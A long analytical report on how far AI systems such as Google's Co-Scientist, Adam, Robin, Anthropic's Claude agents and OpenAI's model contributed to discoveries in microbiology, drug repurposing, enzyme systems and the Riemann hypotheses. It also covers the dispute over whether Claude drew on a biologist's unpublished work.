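4. A ranking agent runs a tournament in which it compares two hypotheses at a time, argues about their merits and picks a winner.
5. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or reworks the best hypotheses. The new versions must compete in the tournament too.
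6. A meta-review agent summarises the criticisms that keep coming up, and the other agents receive this summary in the next round.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If two hypotheses have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the expected chance that the first beats the second is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should therefore beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. After each match, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, with larger changes when the lower-rated hypothesis wins.

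The system criticizes hypotheses only through reading and argument, without experiments. A high rating therefore means only that the model preferred a hypothesis to its rivals. The system can revise a hypothesis when it finds a contradiction in the literature, but it cannot discover that a well-argued idea is false if nobody has published the evidence.

### What the team asked and what came back

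Penadés's team gave the system a single page of background that included two relevant papers. One was the 2023 paper on cf-PICIs, and the other described a computational method for finding PICIs and similar elements in bacterial genomes. The team asked why cf-PICIs, unlike related elements, occur in so many species. The system could also search the published literature. News reports differ on how much the team provided. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* mentions a short prompt, while Horizons lists a question, an introduction and references.

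Two days later it returned a ranked list with five main suggestions:

1. The heads of cf-PICIs can join with tails from a wide range of phages.
2. cf-PICIs have ways of inserting themselves into the chromosomes of many species.
3. They enter cells by a route that does not depend on the usual surface molecules.
4. The phages they exploit, and conditions in the environment, determine how far they spread.
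5. They also travel by other means, such as direct contact between bacteria.

The first suggestion matched the unpublished result. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) describe the shared mechanism as cf-PICIs hijacking "diverse phage tails to expand their host range". Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. The laboratory work had also established that heads and tails can meet outside the cell, which explains how so many kinds of tail become available.

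The other four suggestions may matter more for originality, because the researchers did not already have the answers. Penadés said that all four made sense. He said his team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. Gottweis and colleagues likewise report that some of the five led to new lines of research in their laboratories. The suggestions are therefore useful, but they could still turn out to be false.

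### How much the earlier papers gave away

The podcast description for The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* credits the system with proposing the hypothesis "entirely on its own". New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025) disputes this, because the 2023 paper the team supplied already said that cf-PICIs steal phage tails. Penadés himself told the magazine that everything had already been published, in separate pieces. The newsletter post *ay ay ay ai* also notes that the laboratory already knew where the tails came from and was puzzled only by the wide range of hosts.

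The remaining step looks short once the known facts are put together. The 2023 paper reported that cf-PICIs depend on stolen tails, and textbooks explain that a phage's tail determines which bacteria it can infect. The question stated that cf-PICIs occur in many species. If they use tails to enter all those species, they probably use many kinds of tail. The question's wording also helped, because asking how cf-PICIs differ from related elements draws attention to the fact that they make their own heads.

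Specialists had not taken this step because they thought a head could only get a tail from a phage in the same cell. New Scientist suggests that the system may have missed this apparent restriction. That would make its success partly a matter of luck, since ignoring a real restriction would have led it to a wrong answer. If it had recognised the assumption and decided it was unnecessary, it would have done something closer to what Kekulé did with the carbon chain. The match between the two answers does not show which of these happened. A better test would be to ask the system where a head could meet a tail from a phage that infects another species, and what experiment would show it.

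Even so, the hypothesis isn't trivial just because its pieces were already in print. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some studies linked fish oil to changes in blood viscosity, and others linked blood viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. He proposed that fish oil might help with the syndrome, a connection no publication had made. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, cites this as evidence that scattered publications can contain hypotheses nobody has noticed, because no person can read them all. By that standard, joining the pieces about phage tails was a contribution, although the system had far less searching to do than Swanson because the team had given it the key paper.

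The papers also did not establish which hypothesis was correct. They did not rule out the system's other four suggestions, and the specialists' own assumption counted against the first. The correct hypothesis therefore went slightly beyond what the material established. In the forum thread *sparks of original thought*, one commenter adds that the objection about the 2023 paper applies only to the leading hypothesis. That objection does not show whether earlier work also revealed the suggestion that was new to Penadés's team.

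Headlines made the achievement look larger by comparing the system's two days with the team's ten years. The team had been pondering the topic for more than a decade, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. But much of that time went into experiments, including those that revealed cf-PICIs, and the system started from their results. The hypothesis it produced saves time only if somebody has a reason to choose and test it.

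People who knew the answer also chose the question and the background reading. RAND argues that combining known facts into a correct new one is fairly easy, and that the hard part is finding a result that is interesting and important. Here people had done much of the hard part by picking a question worth asking that had an answer within reach. Ranking the right hypothesis first is also only weak evidence that the tournament picks winners well. If exactly one of five suggestions is right, a random order will put it first one time in five.

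### Drugs for liver scarring and leukaemia

In May 2026, *Nature* published a fuller account of the system, by then called Co-Scientist. Google DeepMind (2026) announced it as a partner for developing hypotheses "in life sciences and beyond". In two of its projects, researchers used the system to look for new uses for drugs, then tested its suggestions.

The more informative project concerned liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, gave the system a single, carefully prepared prompt. Peltz then tested three drugs the system had suggested and two he had picked himself on small clusters of lab-grown human liver tissue. According to Google DeepMind (2026), two of the system's three drugs blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate, while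 neither of Peltz's showed any benefit.

This was a real test, because the system's three drugs could have failed, and one did. But five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert. If two of the five drugs work and all five were split at random, three to the system and two to Peltz, the system would get both working drugs 30% of the time.

The best candidate was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, which Google DeepMind says blocked 91% of "a damage response that can drive liver scarring". *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports this as a 91% reduction in the changes that a signalling protein called TGFβ causes in how cells package their DNA. The figure does not measure how much scar tissue disappeared, and the result comes from laboratory tissue, not patients. A handful of papers had already mentioned one of the successful drugs in connection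 with liver fibrosis, so the system's achievement was partly to find a neglected possibility.

Specialists selected drugs from the system's suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and tested them on cancer cells. KIRA6, an experimental compound and one of the less familiar candidates, halved the survival of one line of leukaemia cells at 13 nanomoles per litre, but halving survival in two other lines took about 500 and 800. Such results justify further experiments, but many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish later prove too toxic or ineffective in people.

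In both projects the system proposed the drugs, and people posed the problem, decided what to test, did the laboratory work and judged the results.

### The robot scientist Adam

In the 2000s, a laboratory robot called Adam had already carried out much more of this work without a language model. It formed hypotheses about the genes of baker's yeast and tested them. King, who led the project, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment.

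Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes make the enzymes, the proteins that speed up those reactions. Adam stored what was known about yeast's chemistry as logical statements. To find a missing gene, it looked for genes that make the same enzyme in other organisms, then searched yeast's DNA for similar ones. When it found a close match, it hypothesised that this gene makes the enzyme in yeast. It then deduced what should happen if the hypothesis were true, for example that yeast without the gene would grow differently when given certain nutrients. The robot grew and measured the yeast, and the software analysed the measurements.

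Adam assigned its competing hypotheses probabilities and revised them after each experiment. Suppose that two genes, A and B, are equally likely to make an enzyme. An experiment produces a result that has a 90% chance of occurring if A is responsible and a 20% chance if B is. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of A is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

The opposite result would have lowered it to about 0.11. Adam also used its hypotheses to choose experiments, giving priority to those that would help distinguish between competing hypotheses.

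King's team reported in 2009 that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Its experiments supported 12 hypotheses for which the team knew of no earlier evidence, and people confirmed some of its conclusions by hand. A literature search found strong existing evidence for six of the 20. Adam had treated those six as open questions because its database was incomplete.

Adam's range was very narrow. Each of its hypotheses was that a particular gene encodes a particular enzyme, and people had designed the logical language, the experiments and the method of analysis. That language could not express the idea that a virus's head picks up a tail outside the cell, so Adam could not have suggested it. Co-Scientist can propose an explanation in nearly any field but, unlike Adam, has no laboratory to test it in.

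### Robin

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, comes closer to combining the two. It links agents that search the literature with an agent called Finch that analyses laboratory data. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues described it in *Nature* in May 2026, on the same day the Co-Scientist paper appeared.

The researchers asked Robin for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read about the disease and suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris, which these cells normally do by swallowing it. It then proposed a laboratory test of this ability and a list of drugs to try. People ran the experiments and passed the data to Finch. One drug, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells swallow more. Robin used this result to propose more drugs, including ripasudil, another ROCK blocker,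 which doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma. Ripasudil also worked in the cells. According to Robin's developers, nobody had previously proposed it for dry macular degeneration.

To find out how the drug worked, Robin also suggested measuring which genes became more active in the treated cells. Finch's analysis pointed to ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions.

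Unlike Co-Scientist in the bacterial study, Robin interpreted new measurements and used them to change what it proposed next. But it mainly built on a success by finding a second drug of the same type. That does not test the ability to give up a belief that the evidence refutes, which is where agents in other evaluations have most often failed. The larger hypothesis, that getting the cells to consume more debris will preserve patients' sight, also remains untested. Nature Asia notes that the treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

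King classes hypothesis revision in Co-Scientist and Robin as partial because they revise by updating text, whereas Adam used logic. If hypotheses have explicit probabilities, a result that is unlikely under one hypothesis must lower that hypothesis's probability relative to its rivals. A language model that rewrites a paragraph has no such rule and can explain the result away.

### Which steps people still perform

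The table shows who did what in each project.

| Step | Co-Scientist, bacterial DNA | Co-Scientist, liver drugs | Robin | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People | People chose the disease, Robin the approach | People chose the field and type of question |
| Forming the hypothesis | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Choosing the experiment | People, beforehand | People | Machine | Machine, from a fixed range |
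| Carrying it out | People, beforehand | People | People | Machine |
| Interpreting the results | People | People | Machine, with human checks | Machine, with some human checks |
| Revising the hypothesis | Not attempted | Not attempted | Machine | Machine |

King proposes a scale of scientific autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 2, a system may propose hypotheses or experiments, but people repeatedly have to select, approve or pass on information. At level 3, it selects and carries out experiments and updates its model, but people set the question and the range of actions. Co-Scientist and Robin fit level 2 and Adam fits level 3, although Adam's hypotheses were much simpler. The scale measures how much people have to intervene, and King stresses that a system at level 5 could still produce trivial or incorrect work.

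Physical work is only one obstacle to a higher level of autonomy. King says more autonomous systems would also have to invent new kinds of experiment, recognise when an instrument is inadequate, and distinguish a failed theory from a failed experiment. The householder with the water meter faced that last problem too. A robot that measures poor growth in yeast has to determine whether the missing gene or a badly filled well caused it. Always rejecting the hypothesis would discard true ideas when the equipment was faulty, but always attributing the result to the equipment would mean that no experiment could count against a hypothesis.

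## Claude's search for new enzyme systems and the dispute over who found one first

Google's AI co-scientist answered a question that people had picked because they already knew the answer. Anthropic tried a more open-ended search. On 23 September 2026, the company announced that hundreds of Claude agents had searched a huge sequence database and found a group of viral genes that, as far as it knew, nobody had described before. Within a week, a biologist in Copenhagen said that his own unpublished work described the same genes, and that he had used Claude heavily in that work.

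### A search for reverse transcriptases

Cells normally copy DNA into RNA, a related molecule that carries the instructions for making proteins. An enzyme called a reverse transcriptase copies RNA into DNA instead. HIV needs one to insert its genes into human chromosomes, and bacteria often use theirs to defend themselves against phages, the viruses that infect them. In bacteria, the gene for a reverse transcriptase is often next to other DNA whose products work with the enzyme, such as a gene for a second protein or a stretch that the cell copies into RNA but never turns into protein. Biologists looking for new systems therefore examine the DNA around the enzyme's gene.

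There is far too much DNA on record for anyone to read it all. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that researchers usually use programs to sort sequences by features chosen in advance. These programs miss unusual features that nobody thought to list. An expert might notice them, but can look at only a tiny part of the data. Yoon and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wanted to know whether a language model could notice such features on a much larger scale.

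*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team gave Claude a single brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. The agents ran on Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks.

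In about 21 hours, about 950 agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. These are the announcement's round figures, and those in the preprint are 949 sessions, 3,564 candidates and 19 reports.

The system that made the news came from a side investigation. One agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agent called the DNA "spectacular". It then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature for an earlier description and filed a report for people to review.

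### Why the repeats recall CRISPR

Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene, and an array of repeating DNA. The array contains 3 to 21 copies of a repeat about 200 letters long. Earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, but according to Anthropic, nobody seems to have spotted the partner gene or the array before Claude did.

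CRISPR also involves an array of repeats. Many bacteria keep short pieces of DNA from viruses that attacked them or their ancestors, with the same repeat between the pieces. The cell copies this array into RNA and cuts the RNA into short guides. Each guide leads a protein encoded by a nearby *cas* gene to matching DNA, which the protein cuts. Biologists turned this into a gene-editing method by supplying their own guides.

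ART has no *cas* genes, so the resemblance is in its layout, which places an enzyme next to an array that could supply many different RNAs. Anthropic argues that the resemblance should be taken seriously because only a handful of known systems combine these features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. It is reasonable to suspect that ART does something similar, but a handful of cases is a small basis for a prediction.

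Anthropic's scientists tested part of this idea in the laboratory and found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin reports that in previously published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, the array accounted for up to 8% of all phage RNA 15 minutes into the infection. A phage that makes this much of an RNA probably has a use for it. The comparison with CRISPR would have been much weaker if the array had produced no RNA.

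The experiments did not show what the system is for. Yoon and colleagues have yet to demonstrate any activity by the enzyme, whether on these RNAs or on anything else. Nobody knows what the partner gene does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a "Claude-led discovery" that might turn out to be a new way to edit genes, but no experiment has shown ART editing anything.

### What people contributed

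Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the search as having "only high-level direction from our scientists". According to the company, people wrote the initial prompt and later did the laboratory work, while the agents decided for themselves which candidates were interesting.

People also made several important choices before the agents started. They chose the database, built the software that ran the agents, and picked reverse transcriptases, a promising family of enzymes to search because its members so often have partners. The same Anthropic team also works on training Claude in biology, so the team's expertise could influence the search through the model as well as through the prompt. Afterwards, people reviewed the reports and studied ART in the laboratory.

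Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He said such AI systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw a real change, because an agent started from a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data.

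These two views are compatible. The brief was much broader than the page of background that the co-scientist received, and it did not tell the agents to look for repeats. Noticing them was the agent's own contribution, although people had chosen a promising place for it to look. A single success is weak evidence of how good the agents' judgement is in general. A better measure would be how many of their other reports lead to findings.

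### Mestre's account

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, made his claim public in The New York Times. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), The Irish Times' republication of the New York Times article, says that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, a summary of the article by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, Mestre said that he and his team had worked on this enzyme system for four years and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three. They had not published their findings.

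He told CNN in October that he had kept drafts of his doctoral dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. He said the overlap went beyond two groups studying similar proteins and called it "essentially the same finding". He added in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), an interview published on 16 October, that his team calls the systems "jumbotrons" and that both groups had found the same genes in the same viruses. Claude had also been able to read his project files on Google Drive and his messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, through extensions.

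Mestre's claim is more limited than Sabah's headline, which presents it as an allegation of theft. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and he says he cannot prove Claude drew on it. He mainly objects to the word "autonomous". He thinks the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word implies, since experts had set a narrow problem and prepared the data. He would call the result AI-assisted science even if Claude had reached it without any help from his work.

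Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude had not trained on users' input, and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records. It did not respond to CNN's later request for comment. Mestre's findings were unpublished, so Anthropic's first claim does not conflict with his account. If his account is right, ART was already known when Claude found it, and whether it was new to Claude depends on whether Anthropic's claims about training and access are true.

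### What would show whether Claude had seen the work

When Mestre discussed his dissertation with Claude, or Claude opened a document on his Google Drive, the text became part of the model's input for that conversation but did not change the model's weights. His findings could have reached the agents through the model's weights only if Anthropic had later used the stored conversations, or something derived from them, in training. They could also have reached the agents if a person had put them in the prompt or an agent had found them during the search.

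The match between the two findings does not show whether the discovery was independent, because anyone who studies the same phages will find the same genes, whether or not they have heard of Mestre. Details that the DNA does not determine would be much stronger evidence. Independent discovery would be hard to believe if an agent had used the word "jumbotron", repeated a mistake from one of Mestre's drafts or drawn the boundaries of the system in the same arbitrary place.

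The transcript shows the agent examining the sequence directly, and Yoon and colleagues trace its recognition of the repeats to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This suggests that the agent saw the repeats in the DNA rather than reciting a description. But it does not explain why the agent judged the repeats worth reporting. A model trained on Mestre's notes might also have seen the repeats for itself, and the notes might have made it more inclined to treat them as exciting.

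Anthropic's training records would be better evidence if they showed where the data for Mythos 5 came from at every stage, including reinforcement learning and any examples that another model wrote from user conversations. An auditor could then check whether the data included anything from Mestre's account, what the account's settings had allowed, and whether he had entered the relevant material before the training data were final. The auditor would also need the complete logs of the search, including every prompt and every document the agents retrieved.

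If training records showed that none of Mestre's material went into training, and logs showed that none of it reached the agents, that would rule out the leak he is worried about. If the records showed that his analyses had gone into training, Anthropic could no longer present ART as new to Claude, though it might still be unclear whether they had affected the result. Mestre's dated drafts could establish that he found the system first, but not that Claude learned about it from him. So far, outsiders have only Anthropic's account of its training data and Mestre's account of his unpublished work.

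Researchers could also give the same stretch of DNA to an older model whose training ended before Mestre began using Claude for this work. If that model flagged the repeats as unusual, the discovery would not have needed his notes. They could also ask Mythos 5, without showing it any DNA, which jumbo phages have a reverse transcriptase next to an array of repeats. A correct and detailed answer would suggest that the model had learned about the system in training. A wrong answer would be weaker evidence that it had not, because training can influence what a model notices without enabling it to recall the source.

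This problem is easier to prevent than to investigate afterwards. In an earlier project, described in Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed small proteins to attach to particular target proteins. Most of the targets were well studied, so Anthropic added two new ones for which Claude could not have learned of successful designs in training or online. Outside laboratories confirmed designs for 14 of the 15 targets with usable results, and the one failure was a well-studied target. A search for unknown genes cannot use exactly the same safeguard, because nobody knows beforehand what it will find, but researchers could restrict the search to DNA sequenced after the model's training ended.

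Mestre has stopped using Claude. He wants AI companies to ask for explicit consent instead of relying on unclear default settings, to separate the data a model reads during a task from the data it trains on, and to let researchers check which connected services an agent can access. These rules would protect unpublished research and make it easier for companies to show that a discovery was their model's own.

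### Noticing a pattern and explaining it

Some biologists objected to the announcement for a reason unrelated to Mestre. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article about a widely shared post by the biologist Lucas Harrington. Harrington argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Harrington wants a high standard now so that people will appreciate it when an AI does discover a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

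In its announcement, Anthropic emphasizes how discoveries begin, noting that restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at specific sequences, came from studying how bacteria destroy viral DNA, and that CRISPR first drew attention as an odd repeat in the DNA of certain bacteria. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the ART work "genuinely intriguing" and thought it deserved further investigation.

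The history of CRISPR also supports Harrington. Japanese researchers came across the repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they belong to an immune system until twenty years later. Only that explanation made gene editing possible. Examples like this are also a biased sample, because people forget the many oddities that led to nothing.

Work on other bacterial reverse transcriptases shows how much an explanation of the mechanism can add, and nobody has one for ART. *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase* describes a defence system called DRT10, in which the enzyme works with an RNA to make DNA with the same sequence repeated many times. The researchers identified the features of the RNA that control this repetition. According to IFLScience's *Scientists Thought They Knew How New DNA Was Made*, another system, DRT3, contains two reverse transcriptases.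 One copies an RNA in the usual way, while the other has no RNA to copy and uses a few of its own amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as the template. Researchers discovered this by imaging the molecules with an electron microscope.

Still, noticing the repeats was not trivial, because the agent had to recognise that repeats of this kind do not normally occur beside such an enzyme. In Peirce's account, the search for a hypothesis begins with a surprising fact, and a fact is surprising only to someone who knows what to expect. The agent's recognition is some evidence of comprehension, and a program with a fixed list of features could not have done it. According to MIT Technology Review's article, reducing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring is also legitimate scientific work, and it is notable that a general-purpose chatbot did it.

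The repeats could be observed directly, by anyone who looked at that stretch of DNA and counted them. The claim that the enzyme, the partner and the array work together goes beyond what was observed, because neighbouring genes can have unrelated functions. The idea that the RNAs direct the enzyme goes further still, and is a hypothesis, but a vague one, because it doesn't specify what the RNAs direct the enzyme to do.

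The agent checked its observation by counting the repeats and searching for earlier descriptions, and either check could have produced evidence against it. However, the search could not have found Mestre's work because he had not published it. People carried out the only laboratory test, which showed that the array produces RNA. The next step would be to disable the enzyme or delete the array in a living phage and see what changes. If the phage infected bacteria just as well without the array, the array might be useful only in other conditions, or it might have no use.

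## AI proofs of open problems in mathematics

Mathematics avoids two difficulties of the biological cases. Outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's training data, but if a problem was considered open when training ended, the data can't have included a published proof unless a forgotten paper had already solved it. Somebody may also have an unpublished proof, as Mestre had unpublished findings. Checking a proof also needs no laboratory, because a computer can do it.

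In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave people a week to solve ten research questions with their AI models. Mathematicians had picked questions that were unlikely to be in any training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

AI proofs are often checked in Lean, a programming language in which people or models write out a proof in enough detail for a program to verify every inference. People still have to read the final statement to make sure it matches what they meant to prove, but it is usually only a few lines long, whatever the length of the proof.

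The parts of a new proof may still be familiar, since a model has read many earlier theorems. It is also hard to judge in mathematics whether an idea went beyond what the material settled, because a theorem follows from the axioms. In one sense, known mathematics had already settled the theorem, just as the rules of multiplication settle 13 × 14. But known mathematics doesn't show which route leads to a proof, so a mathematician guesses at a route and tests the guess by trying to complete the argument.

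### What the quasi-Riemann hypothesis says

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results by an internal model. One of them settled the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. Both concern the zeta function,

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum is finite when the real part of the complex number *s* is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other values of *s*. Leonhard Euler showed that the sum also equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function contains information about the primes. Much of that information lies in its zeros, the values of *s* at which the function equals 0. Apart from some well-understood ones, the zeros all have real parts between 0 and 1. Each of these others adds a ripple of height roughly *x*^*β* to the number of primes below *x*, where *β* is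 the zero's real part.

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all have real part exactly 1/2. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that their real parts are all at most some fixed number below 1. OpenAI's model proved this with a limit of 7/8. Earlier theorems had excluded zeros only from a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows, so they gave no fixed limit below 1.

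There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰. Ignoring smaller factors, the standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 10⁷⁰ if the limit is 7/8, and by at most about 10⁴⁰ if it is 1/2. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker limit of 7/8.

### How the proof works

The proof uses cubic Gauss sums, which mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century. The sum for a prime *p* adds the cosines of the angles 360° × *n*³/*p* for every whole number *n* from 0 to *p* − 1. For *p* = 7 the total is about 4.74. Dividing this by 2√7, its largest possible size, gives 0.90. The scaled sums for other primes are scattered between −1 and 1.

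If cubic Gauss sums were scattered evenly, a million of them would add up to about a thousand, the square root of a million. Samuel Patterson found that *N* cubic Gauss sums, not restricted to primes, add up to about *N*^(5/6), which is 100,000 for a million of them (Quanta Magazine, 2022). They behave like random numbers with a slight bias toward positive values. Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech later developed tools for studying this bias, though they were not targeting the zeta function's zeros.

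Baiying Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, sets out OpenAI's argument in detail. It calculates one average in two ways and shows that a zero too far to the right would make the answers disagree. In outline:

1. The argument moves from the ordinary whole numbers to a triangular grid of complex numbers, where cube roots of 1 are available. The grid has its own zeta function. Every zero of the ordinary zeta function with a positive real part is also a zero of the new one, so it is enough to study the grid.
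2. It forms a weighted average of cubic Gauss sums. These sums are the coefficients of a "cubic theta function", which has a strong symmetry. The symmetry makes many terms cancel, so if *Z* measures the length of the average, its size is at most about *Z*^(3/16).
3. It rewrites the same average by Poisson summation, a standard method that turns a sum over a grid into a sum over waves. One main term now contains the reciprocal of the grid's zeta function. A reciprocal becomes infinite where the function is zero, so a zero with real part *β* would make this term grow like *Z*^(*β* − 11/16).
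4. The rewritten average also contains many other terms, with reciprocals of relatives of the zeta function. They could be large too and cancel the main term. The argument excludes this by showing that a badly placed zero of a relative would force two other sums to be unusually large at once, which can happen for only a few relatives.

Because both calculations describe the same average, the main term cannot outgrow the limit from step 2. Therefore

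*β* − 11/16 ≤ 3/16, so *β* ≤ 14/16 = 7/8

A zero with real part 0.95, for example, would make the main term grow like *Z*^0.2625, but the symmetry allows only about *Z*^0.1875. The full proof first reaches 11/12, then uses that result, along with carefully chosen prime factors and sharper estimates, to reach 7/8.

The Möbius function *μ* connects Gauss sums to the zeros of the zeta function. *μ*(*n*) is 1 if *n* is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if the number is odd, and 0 if a prime repeats. The reciprocal of the zeta function is the sum of *μ*(*n*)/*n*ˢ. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (Ji, 2026) gives a version of the proof with fourth powers instead of cubes, which makes the connection easier to see. For numbers without repeated prime factors, the square of a suitably scaled Gauss sum equals *μ* times a simple factor, so the Gauss sums already contain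 the signs that encode the primes.

### Which of its ideas were new

Each of these ingredients was already known. Patterson and Tomio Kubota had studied the cubic theta function and its symmetry decades earlier, Poisson summation is a standard textbook tool, and number theorists routinely limit how many relatives of the zeta function can have badly placed zeros. The plan that joined them was new, and Dunn described the proof as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called it "the most significant AI-for-math achievement so far". But according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), it introduced no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected a proof to need some.

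Xie (2026) reaches a similar verdict in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of the proofs of 38 problems from OpenAI's release. The survey graded the proofs' main devices as new, a new combination, incremental or unclear. It classed the quasi-Riemann proof as a combination "leaning new". It graded some devices in other proofs as new, but found no new foundational theory in any of the 38. The grades are provisional because they come from AI readings of the proofs and incomplete searches of the literature.

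In Boden's terms, then, the proof is a combination, like Harvey's comparison of the heart to a pump. Even so, Dunn, who had helped build some of the tools, said in Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* that seeing them in the proof was "unexpected". If the people who knew the parts best had not seen how they fit together, the proof may have been hard to find even if it is "only recombination".

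Mathematicians have already shown some understanding of the argument by changing it. Ji replaced cubes with fourth powers and got a shorter proof, though with a much weaker limit of 599/600. Liu adjusted the lengths in the average and lowered the limit from 0.875 to about 0.874957, then proved that no further adjustment of this kind would improve it. Thorner's *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (2026) extended a related strategy to the zeta functions of all number fields. These changes answer what-if questions of the kind that Gonzalez Barman and colleagues proposed for testing understanding.

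Some of the credit also belongs to AI systems. Liu used OpenAI's Codex in the search for better limits, and Thorner's proofs came from AxiomProver, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean. Dunn and others are still trying to work out why the original method succeeds and how far it can be extended.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Six weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He published the proof only in Lean, in a form that nobody could read. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, puts its length at 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. The day after the announcement, independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had verified every step.

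*The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the library also contains a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim for a large family of related functions. A separate file states those theorems using only Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, so a reader can check what the computer has proved without reading the proofs. On the same day, mathematicians learned of a rival 900-page proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI. It is still under review, and readers have reported several problems with it.

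Alpöge described his method as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who had worked on a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's idea resembles the way repeated zeros sharply limit how many different zeros a polynomial can have. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point on a list, the list can contain at most ten points. But nobody knew how to produce repeated zeros for the ordinary whole numbers.

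Alpöge had found a simple setting in which two ideas could be combined, and he steered the work towards a similar setting for the real problem. A chain of theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one space to another, took the place of repeated zeros. Claude suggested using about √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes up to *X*, or about a thousand lifts for *X* = 1,000,000. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

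That suggestion was a hypothesis in this report's sense, because nothing Alpöge describes had shown that such a long chain would work, and it could have failed when Claude tried to complete the proof. But his account is the only evidence of who thought of what, and he warns that some of his descriptions paraphrase summaries by Claude that might make no sense.

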